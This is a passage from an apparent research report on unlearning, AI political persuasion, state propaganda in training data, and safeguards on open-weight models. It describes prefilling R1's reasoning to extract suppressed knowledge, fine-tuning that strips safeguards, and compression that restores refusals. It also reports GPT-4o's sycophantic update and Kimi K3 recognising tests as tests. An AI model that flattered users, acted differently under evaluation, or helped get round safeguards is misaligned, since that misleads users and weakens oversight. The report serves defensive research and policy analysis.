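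Not every study finds that conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two large studies, says that chatbots persuade people effectively, "although not extraordinarily".

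### Is persuasion a skill that a developer could remove?

A model's persuasiveness depends partly on its general ability and partly on how its developer finishes training it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a tenfold increase in training computation raised persuasiveness by about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size, but that OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages, differed by 3.5 points. A developer can therefore presumably make a model less persuasive without making it smaller.

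Deciding what the model should unlearn is much harder. The most persuasive models used a lot of information in their arguments. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Many people fear that personal details about the participant would make AI manipulative, but these added only 0.4 points on average. A forget set aimed at the main source of persuasion would therefore have to include facts about hospitals, housing and tax.

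Removing only the false claims would probably not help much either, because the errors do not seem to be what changed people's minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. The most persuasive settings did tend to produce more errors. For example, 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

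The effect of a style of argument also varies by model. Chen and colleagues found that the same fact-based instructions reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points but slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4's. A model that had unlearned one way of arguing could still use others.

One part of the British study comes close to testing a forget set for persuasion. The researchers fine-tuned open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations they had collected. The models became more accurate but not reliably more persuasive, so unlearning the same conversations may not make a model much less persuasive. This evidence is indirect, because unlearning could still damage a skill that training on the same data failed to improve.

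Another technique worked better and did not change the persuading model's weights. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model selected the one to send. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who downloads an unlearned model could do the same, as long as some of its replies are more persuasive than others.

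Developers could instead train models to refuse to argue for political positions. Every model in Chen and colleagues' first experiment argued as instructed, so this training could change models' behavior a lot. But fine-tuning can undo these refusals in an open-weight model.

### Why a trial does not predict an election

An election effect depends on how many voters have such conversations as well as on how persuasive the conversations are. Let $r$ be the share of voters who have one, $e$ the share of those whose vote it changes, and $p$ the share of the changes that last until polling day. The share of all votes that change is

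$$\Delta=r\,e\,p$$

Suppose 2 per cent of voters have a persuasive conversation, 3 per cent of those voters change their vote as a result, and a third of the changes last. Then $\Delta$ is 0.0002, or 1,000 votes among 5 million, which could decide only a very close race. If half of voters had such a conversation, the total would be 25,000 votes.

The experiments do not give reliable values for these quantities. They mostly measured opinions on a scale, and a person can move three points towards a candidate without changing their vote. Participants were also paid. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, people can close the chat, and they hear from friends, journalists and the other side. If both campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out.

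The share of voters that AI reaches is growing, though. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) reports an American survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Asking a chatbot for information is different from having it argue with you, but the chatbot's provider can still influence the answer.

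### What influence operations have done

Influence operations use AI mainly to produce content cheaply. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) describes CopyCop, a network of news-style websites that spreads material from a pro-Russian operation called Storm-1516. Language models can rewrite press articles as propaganda for such sites. The paper looks for features that distinguish propaganda from mainstream news, such as vague language, opinion in place of reporting, and few sources.

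A forget set of such articles would share many features with ordinary opinion columns. The model could also still summarise a news report and change its tone, which is all the operator needs. Pictures raise a similar problem. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) describes tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. A model that can draw a man, a mailbox and some envelopes can draw that scene even if its training data contained nothing like it.

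Plenty of evidence shows that people are making political content with AI. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. But spending does not measure how many votes the advertisements changed. Evidence of foreign operations is less clear. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that those countries had used chatbots to plan propaganda campaigns, but that it was unclear whether they were doing so for the midterms.

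A false story can reach chatbots within a day. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that researchers linked the video to Storm-1516 and that more than 850,000 people viewed it on the first day. The next morning, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation.

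A day is too short for a company to retrain its models on new web pages, so the chatbots almost certainly found the claim through online search. Unlearning could not have prevented this, because the claim was not in the weights. The view count does not show how many viewers were Texan voters, how many believed the video, or whether anyone voted differently.

Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat this kind of material. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of Russian propaganda sites, in a third of their answers to relevant questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern and found that only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They used 13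 prompts, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots refer to these sites mainly when reliable sources have written little on a subject, a gap researchers call a data void. If so, warning users when a chatbot has few reliable sources would help more than making it unlearn the sites.

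### How much does propaganda in training data matter?

Propaganda also enters a model's weights during training, which gives unlearning a clearer target. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. They gathered about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected, then searched CulturaX for web pages that shared many five-word sequences with those articles.

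About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. On pages that mentioned certain leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the training had no effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 articles called China a democracy.

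Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 countries, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the country's own language where there was less press freedom. The main results also held for newer models. Comparing languages shows that the slant differs, but not which answer is closer to neutral.

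A developer who wanted to unlearn this material could not rely on a list of websites. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text. *SWARM* (2026) found the same problem with Russian propaganda in search results, where a list of known propaganda sites missed most of the documents that supported a given narrative. Matching the text itself works better, as Waight and colleagues showed, though it misses articles that make the same argument in different words.

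Even a complete forget set might leave much of the slant in place. Ordinary Chinese web text also made Llama's answers more favourable to the government, though less than the scripted articles did. Unlearning also cannot restore critical writing that censorship removed before anyone could collect it.

The scale of the problem depends on the language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured state media in a large collection of web text. Among English-language state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The recent increase happened mostly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web text. But state media fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all English pages, so the share from government-controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent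 of all English pages. In Uyghur, state media made up 17.8 per cent of all pages, and more than half of those pages came from government-controlled outlets. Removing that much text could noticeably weaken a model in Uyghur, which already has little text.

Search can also bring back material that a model has unlearned. When the same researchers gave models articles from a country's state media and asked about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that, when people asked questions in their national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic.

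### Is there a neutral model to aim for?

State propaganda is easier to target with unlearning than ordinary political leaning because its source can be identified. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the open training sets it examined. It also found that models' positions on policy issues closely followed those in the data, with a correlation of 0.96 for one fine-tuning dataset, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly.

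This suggests that changing the data would change the slant, but it doesn't show what the data should contain. If 70 per cent of the documents about rent control support it, a developer could unlearn enough of those to make the two sides equal. Others might prefer the model to reflect the views of voters or of economists, and each choice gives a different forget set. As with social bias, a score halfway between two positions is not necessarily fair or accurate.

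### Which political targets can a developer define?

A false claim is easier to define than a slant. Independent fact-checkers can establish that it is false, and a developer can collect texts that repeat it. But current methods do not remove claims well. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that unlearning mostly suppressed the exact examples used for it and had little effect on paraphrases. This limits its use against rumours, because people reword them in retelling.

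Misinformation is also hard to unlearn in models that handle both pictures and text. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tested five methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had 59.7 per cent accuracy on a classification test of the false information before unlearning. Successful unlearning should have lowered this accuracy, but afterwards it was between 57.5 and 64.7 per cent. It was 63.8 per cent with the method that most changed the model's written answers, so the model could probably still recognise false information that it had stopped including in those answers.

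Suppressing a false claim also does not make a model truthful. A model that has unlearned a false polling date may still not give voters the correct one. *CURaTE* (2026) notes that a model can pass a test of unlearning by giving a different wrong answer, so the paper measures whether the model says something like "I don't know" instead.

Unlearning whole narratives is a newer aim. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) introduces LENS to evaluate it. A narrative such as "sanctions are ruining Europe" is harder to define than a single claim because it can consist of true reports about high energy prices, chosen to support one conclusion.

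Imitation of a particular candidate is also a fairly clear target for unlearning. A developer could collect recordings or photographs of a politician and make a model worse at reproducing their voice or face, much like handling a request to remove one person's data. The protection would be limited, because a user could supply a photograph or recording in the prompt, or fine-tune an open-weight model on a few of the many that are public. It also wouldn't prevent videos of invented whistleblowers, which Storm-1516 is known for, because these don't need to show the candidate.

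### What democracies would lose

The knowledge that makes political deception possible also helps people resist it. UTS describes a quick test in which ChatGPT and Copilot identified two stories about Ukraine as false and linked to fact-checkers. A model that had unlearned everything about those stories would be less able to recognise them.

Persuasion can also correct mistaken beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers had ChatGPT try to talk people out of common misconceptions about economics, telling it to be as persuasive as possible without inventing evidence. The chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A developer who weakened a model's ability to persuade would also weaken its ability to correct such misconceptions.

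Removing political skills from public models would also make ordinary political work harder, for example for a tenant who wants help writing to a councillor or a small campaign that cannot afford a speechwriter. Large campaigns could still pay people to write for them, so money might become a bigger advantage in politics.

Unlearning cannot fix lost trust or concentrated control, whatever the forget set contains. People may stop believing genuine videos because they know fakes exist, regardless of what a particular model can produce. If most voters get their political information from three companies, those companies have great influence even if every answer is accurate. Unlearning could increase that influence by giving each company another way to decide what its users can find out.

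### Who may choose the targets?

Some developers already make political choices about training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They excluded sites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network. That network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers. The developers argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so Russian web text on some subjects reflects the state's position rather than what people think.

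These are good reasons, and the developers state them publicly, but a government could use the same method to remove its critics from a model. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes how authoritarian control of information reappears in the guardrails of language models. Even careful researchers have to make disputable judgements about terms. Waight and colleagues, for example, avoid the word "propaganda" because politicians can use it to attack media they dislike.

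Lists of unacceptable sources also change. Li, Haider and their colleagues used a public database that rates government control of news outlets. In 2025 the database's rating of the American agency that runs Voice of America changed from independent to controlled. If a developer had unlearned all controlled outlets, the change would have added millions of pages to the forget set, including years of reporting from when the agency was still rated independent. Under the 2022 ratings, 82 per cent of English state media in 2025 would count as controlled, instead of 93 per cent.

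A rule can also treat parties alike and still affect them unequally. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots made more inaccurate claims when supporting right-leaning candidates than when supporting left-leaning ones. A developer who unlearned only false claims might therefore remove more of the claims made for right-leaning candidates. That could be justified, but those candidates' supporters would have reason to ask who had checked the claims.

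A developer's decision to restrict a subject is harder to notice when the model unlearns the subject than when it refuses to discuss it. When a chatbot refuses, the user knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. A model that has unlearned the subject may just give a vaguer answer. Vargiu and Nai call for transparency about what companies train their models to do, and this should include what they remove through unlearning. At a minimum, a developer could publish a list of what it removes, the reasons for each removal and a way to challenge them.

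False statements about how to vote are the easiest unlearning targets to justify, because an election authority can say when the polls close or which documents a voter must bring, and parties rarely dispute the answer. But the rules change between elections, so a chatbot that looks them up on the authority's website is more useful than one that has unlearned mistakes about the previous election.

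## What can be done about bias or political slant after the weights are released?

A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version, but it cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. This is a serious problem for bias and political slant, which often become visible only once many people use a model. But public weights also let outsiders look for these faults and retrain the model themselves. In 2025, the search company Perplexity retrained a Chinese model that avoided political subjects.

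### Withdrawing a model

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished an update to GPT-4o, a closed-weight model used in ChatGPT, that accidentally made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

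OpenAI's tests before launch had missed the model's sycophancy. Most automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It suspects that several changes together caused the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

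Like social bias, sycophancy may not be visible in any single reply. A model may be right to encourage one nervous user to resign from a job, even though it would be wrong to encourage nearly everyone to do so.

In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that if attackers modify the models, OpenAI can't add safeguards or revoke access. Casper and colleagues contrast the models with GPT-4o, and report that people were downloading the larger one more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

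If gpt-oss had turned out to be as sycophantic as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published a better version, but every company using the old one would have had to hear about the new one, download it and repeat its tests. Changing the system prompt might also have helped less than it would with a closed model, because in OpenAI's tests the gpt-oss models were generally worse than the closed o4-mini at following the system prompt when a user's message contradicted it.

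The ability to withdraw a model helps only if someone notices the fault. Flattery is easy to notice, and OpenAI had user feedback within two days. A woman who receives a lukewarm job reference cannot compare it with the references the same model wrote for men, so a biased model could stay in service for months.

As a precaution, a developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later, which Casper and colleagues call staged deployment. A few days would have been enough to reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy, but a gradual effect on voters' opinions could take far longer to detect than any developer is likely to wait. Such a trial also cannot reveal faults that appear only after other people compress or fine-tune the model.

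### How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China, attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 because it reasoned almost as well as the leading closed models. It also refused many questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or answered them with official positions. *R1dacted* (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that reliably triggered this censorship. The censorship could also affect answers about subjects other than politics, such as finance. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of a question about what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia's share price.

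R1 still had much of the knowledge that it refused to share, because DeepSeek's training had suppressed that knowledge without removing it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model can reveal what it knows when someone else writes the first words of that reasoning. In the paper's example, R1 refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but it described them in detail when its reasoning began with "I know that".

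Perplexity trained R1 further to undo this suppression and published the result as R1 1776. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored subjects and used them to build a system for detecting censorship in several languages. It used this system to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers, then trained R1 on such questions together with factual answers. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts, but it did not disclose their source.

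Perplexity's Hugging Face page for *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human reviewers and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity reported that the model now dealt fully with the censored subjects and did about as well as the original R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

Perplexity also calls the model unbiased, which is harder to establish because a model can answer every question about Taiwan and still favour one side. Since Perplexity has not named the sources of its training answers, outsiders cannot easily check which views it trained the model to express.

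This repair was possible, and safeguards on open-weight models fail, because further training can bring out suppressed knowledge, whether about a massacre or a virus. Further training can also add political slant, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state media.

Access to the weights helps researchers find faults as well as repair them. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that among the studies it reviewed, most of those that fine-tuned models or examined their internal workings needed the weights. Researchers who used closed models almost always only sent them prompts.

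However, a repair has to reach many more people than an attack does, because a repaired copy of a model helps only the people whose software uses it. Everyone who wants to misuse the model can use the same altered copy.

### Censorship that returned after compression

Rager and colleagues tested whether the repair had worked, using a method that does not need a list of sensitive subjects in advance. They wrote the beginning of a model's answer as if it were listing forbidden topics, and let the model continue the list. They then checked which of those topics the model actually refused to help with, and used those as starting points for more lists.

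The researchers first tried this on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data are public. The method found 83 per cent of the 36 topics that Tulu 3's developers had trained it to refuse, compared with 77 per cent when the researchers asked the model what it would refuse. The difference mattered more for R1, where asking directly did not reveal the politically sensitive topics but the new method did.

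The researchers then tested a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. When they compressed it to 8 bits per weight, it refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the uncompressed model discussed. For example, when asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the uncompressed model described the protests, while the compressed one responded that it could not answer.

Perplexity's own service for software developers had the same problem. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the uncompressed model but was running the compressed one. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

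Rounding may have cancelled part of the retraining, as it can with unlearning, but Rager and colleagues did not test this. Compression to 8 bits was enough, which is a little surprising because in the earlier experiments on unlearned models, only the harsher compression to 4 bits brought back much knowledge. Perhaps a small change in the weights is enough to bring back a refusal, since the model has to produce just a few words of apology, whereas reciting a forgotten passage requires every detail.

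The finding covers one model size and one kind of compression. Hugging Face lists 12 compressed versions of the full-size R1 1776, which has 671 billion parameters. Fixing Perplexity's service does not change those copies, so their users have to run their own tests.

### What falls to the people who deploy a model

OpenAI says some companies using gpt-oss will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. To address bias and political slant, a company that deploys an open-weight model can filter its outputs, test it on the tasks it will be used for, and train it further.

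When a bank runs the model for its customers, the bank controls the filter and the customers cannot switch it off, but people who download the model themselves can run it without the filter. A filter can catch a slur or a known false claim about when the polls close, but not a bias that exists only across many outputs, such as a tendency to call women warm more often than men in reference letters.

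Local tests can find this kind of bias if they are large enough. Suppose an employer gives a model pairs of job applications that are identical except for the name. In $b$ pairs the model invites only the first candidate, and in $c$ pairs only the second. If the names make no difference, then

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

will fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about one time in twenty.

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo invited only the White candidate in about 4 per cent of pairs and only the Black candidate in about 1.8 per cent. At those rates, a test with 100 pairs would produce roughly four cases against two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance ($z$ = 0.8). With 500 pairs, the expected $z$ is about 2, close to the usual threshold for significance, so the employer would still miss the gap about half the time. The employer would need about 1,000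 pairs to detect the gap in roughly four tests out of five.

The tests should also use the model as customers or staff will use it, with the same compression, system prompt and languages. Anzen Research, a small group that audited the open-weight model Kimi K3, found that the model's persuasion results changed several-fold between two configurations. Some results on refusals and knowledge reflected the hosting company's filters as well as the model. Kimi K3 also identified almost every test as a test, which is a reason to use realistic cases.

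If a test finds a problem, the company can train the model further with one of the debiasing methods or with ordinary preference training. It then has to repeat the tests, both after this training and after any later training, even if that training has an unrelated purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often fail to detect the damage.

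A school or small charity probably lacks the staff for this and will depend on its supplier. A large buyer, such as a public body, could require its supplier to provide bias test results for the compressed, fine-tuned version it is selling, since results for the original model may no longer apply. Saad Hossain, who led the TamperBench study of altered models, argues in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that governments need more rigorous evidence before they buy AI for services such as healthcare and fraud detection.

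### Tracing versions of a model

Three companies trained the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Meta trained Llama 3.3, DeepSeek trained it further to reason like R1, and Perplexity then trained the result to discuss censored subjects. If an employer finds a bias in such a model, it helps to know which company introduced the bias and which other models may share it.

Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of technique for checking a model's origin or training. A developer can add a watermark, a pattern in the weights or behaviour that identifies the model. Researchers can statistically compare two models' weights to test whether one model descends from the other. A developer can create a cryptographic proof of how it trained a model, for example to show that it left out certain data.

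All three have practical limits. Compression, fine-tuning and merging with another model can make current watermarks undetectable. Comparing two models takes little computation, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and people may upload thousands of new models each day. Cryptographic proofs still require far too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

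Comparing weights can also point to the wrong source. The weights of DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model come from Llama 3.3, but Rager and colleagues found that Llama did not refuse the politically sensitive topics. The refusals presumably came from the full-size R1, whose answers DeepSeek used as training data. Most current methods cannot trace this kind of influence, though Casper and colleagues mention a newer one that might.

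Model names do not help much either. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" brings up about 7,000 models that people have altered to remove safeguards. Perplexity also calls R1 1776 "uncensored", although the company's aim was to restore political information.

With better tracing, a developer that discovers a bias could warn the people who use related models. Those users would still have to test their own copies, because later training may have reduced the bias or made it worse.

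### What developers disclose

Deployers can plan their tests better if they know what the original developer checked. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. The table shows how many of the ten reported each kind of safety measure.

| Safety measure | Families that reported it |
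|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing versions of the model | 0 |

These figures cover only what developers reported, and a developer may have used a measure without reporting it. Gpt-oss was the only family with tampering tests. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its plans for those tests and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. One of the reviewers, METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed METR's six most urgent points.

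OpenAI's tampering tests covered only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For social bias, the model card reports one standard test, BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question does not give enough information to answer it. The unmodified gpt-oss models did about as well as o4-mini. So none of the ten developers reported testing how bias or political slant changes after someone alters the weights.

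A more recent review suggests that disclosure has not improved much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and examined 37 open-weight model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The review measured something different from the count by Casper and colleagues, so it does not show exactly how many developers now publish tampering tests.

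### What EU and US rules ask

In the European Union, the AI Act covers both open-weight and closed general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with it. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling later users about the risks. For bias, the documentation may be the most useful part, because an employer needs to know which groups, languages and tasks the developer tested.

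The United States requires less of developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that developers have no obligation to publish their safety results. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models.

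MacCarthy argues that the review should include open-weight models. A common objection is that testing them is pointless because users can remove their safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove safeguards from closed models too, and that the ordinary use of open models also carries risks. The government could also restrict a dangerous model through the websites that host it and the cloud companies that run it, though this would not reach copies on private computers or services abroad.

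The objection is weaker for social bias than for weapons. Most employers have no reason to make a hiring model less fair, and many will use it nearly unchanged, so results from a test before release would be useful to them. The objection is stronger for political slant, because a propagandist may retrain the model to change the result.

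## What research would extend unlearning to these cases?

Researchers have identified much of the work needed on unlearning for open-weight models, but little of the work needed for bias and effects on democracy. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing open-weight models, several of them about unlearning. Barez and colleagues end their list of problems by recommending that researchers find the specific cases in which unlearning can remove data and develop other ways to control what models can do. Neither agenda explains how to unlearn a social bias, so most proposals for diffuse harms have to come from the experimental evidence.

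| Obstacle | Study that could address it | Origin of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Studies measure recovery in different ways | A common test of what recovery costs | Casper and colleagues |
| Defences fail against unfamiliar attacks | Training against many kinds of tampering | Casper and colleagues |
| Knowledge stays in the weights | Training a model to resemble one that never learned it | Casper and colleagues |
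| Users can supply the missing text | Comparing ignorant and informed models that can search the web | Casper and colleagues |
| Unlearning can reverse a bias | Setting a desired distribution as the target | The evidence on bias |
| Nobody knows which data cause a bias | Training models with and without whole kinds of text | Both agendas raise the general problem |
| Gains may not reach other groups or languages | Testing on groups and languages left out of the forget set | The evidence on bias |
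| Tests on a model do not measure social effects | Field studies of decisions and beliefs | The evidence on hiring and elections |

### What does recovery cost?

Studies of tampering count different things (tokens, training steps, computation or effort), so their results are hard to compare. TamperBench comes closest to a common test, since it tries about 40 settings for each attack on each model. But Hossain and colleagues have so far used it only on models meant to refuse harmful requests, not on models meant to lack the knowledge needed to answer them.

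A version for unlearning could report how much knowledge an attacker recovers on a given budget $B$:

$$R(B)=\max_{a:\,\mathrm{cost}(a)\le B}\;\frac{A_a-A_U}{A_O-A_U}$$

Here $A_O$ is the original model's accuracy on the hazardous subject, $A_U$ is the unlearned model's accuracy, and $A_a$ is the unlearned model's accuracy after attack $a$. Suppose the original scores 64 per cent and the unlearned model 28. If the best attack with 100 training examples raises the score to 46, the attacker has recovered half of the lost accuracy. The budget should cover data and computation, which researchers can count, and skill, which they could measure in a trial with novices and experts.

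The test should count only attacks that leave the model useful. When Hossain and colleagues dropped this condition, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 per cent, so it might not have helped an attacker much.

It should also report the accuracy after the attack. A method whose accuracy rises from 28 to 40 per cent under attack shows a larger increase than one that goes from 45 to 50, but the attacker ends up with a less accurate model. Xiao and colleagues dealt with this by comparing versions of two unlearned models that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack, and their method still reduced recovery.

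Accuracy tests alone can miss information that remains inside a model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds that a model's outputs can suggest successful forgetting while its internal representations still differ from those of a model retrained without that data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a score for how slowly a model relearns forgotten data. The score tracked relearning well in image classifiers, but researchers would need to test it on language models and at several learning rates.

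### Can a defence resist an unfamiliar attack?

Casper and colleagues note that existing defences train against only a narrow class of attacks, and suggest using a more varied set. A defence from June 2026 shows how far a developer can get with one class. PATCHER, introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates a long fine-tuning attack and records the resulting change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

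$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

TAR simulates a new attack for every update, which makes long attacks too expensive. PATCHER reuses the same $\delta$ for many updates.

After the researchers fine-tuned a protected 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful examples from one dataset, it complied with 18 per cent of the requests in a standard set of harmful prompts, compared with 56 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. With a different attack dataset, the figures were 71 and 76 per cent, so most of the protected model's advantage disappeared. The experiments also tested refusals rather than unlearning.

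A better test would leave one kind of attack out of training. For example, researchers could train a defence against fine-tuning, pruning and compression, then attack it by merging the model with another. They would repeat this for each kind of attack. If the defence resists attacks it wasn't trained on, it may also resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Otherwise, developers will have to keep adding attacks to their training.

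### Can unlearning imitate ignorance?

Models trained on filtered data resist relearning better than most unlearned models. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that never learned a subject and using the findings to design better unlearning objectives.

Copying an ignorant model's answers is not enough, as Lee and colleagues found when a formerly bilingual model quickly relearned Korean. An alternative that follows from their result is to copy how slowly the ignorant model learns. Let $\ell_I(t)$ be the ignorant model's loss on hazardous text after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, and $\ell_U(t)$ the unlearned model's. Training could minimise

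$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(\ell_U(t)-\ell_I(t)\big)^2$$

alongside the usual retain loss. A developer who already had an ignorant model of the same size could simply release it, so the method would be useful only if lessons from small pairs of models carried over to large ones. It could also fail as TAR did, by slowing down only the attacks simulated in training. Casper and colleagues accept that there may be fundamental limits to how deeply any method can remove knowledge after training.

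### Does ignorance matter when a model can search the web?

Human experts find answers in their own field more easily than other people do, because they know what to look for. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models, but know of no direct test on large ones.

Researchers could give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same long task, with and without web search. The task should be a safe stand-in for a hazardous one, and no single document should contain the whole solution. If search lets the filtered model catch up, removing knowledge gives little protection against anyone with an internet connection. If the unfiltered model stays well ahead, removal is still worthwhile.

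Related evidence suggests that testing models without search can be misleading. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), every model gave the most unsafe answers when a document it received contained the harmful answer, even though the documents came from relatively safe sources such as Wikipedia. Qwen was the third safest model without documents but the least safe with relevant ones. The benchmark measures whether models refuse, so it doesn't show how well a model without the harmful knowledge would use what it finds.

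### Targets that say when to stop

To avoid reversing a bias, a developer could specify the distribution of outputs they want. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, do this with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_i p^*(a_i)\,\log\frac{p^*(a_i)}{p_\theta(a_i)}$$

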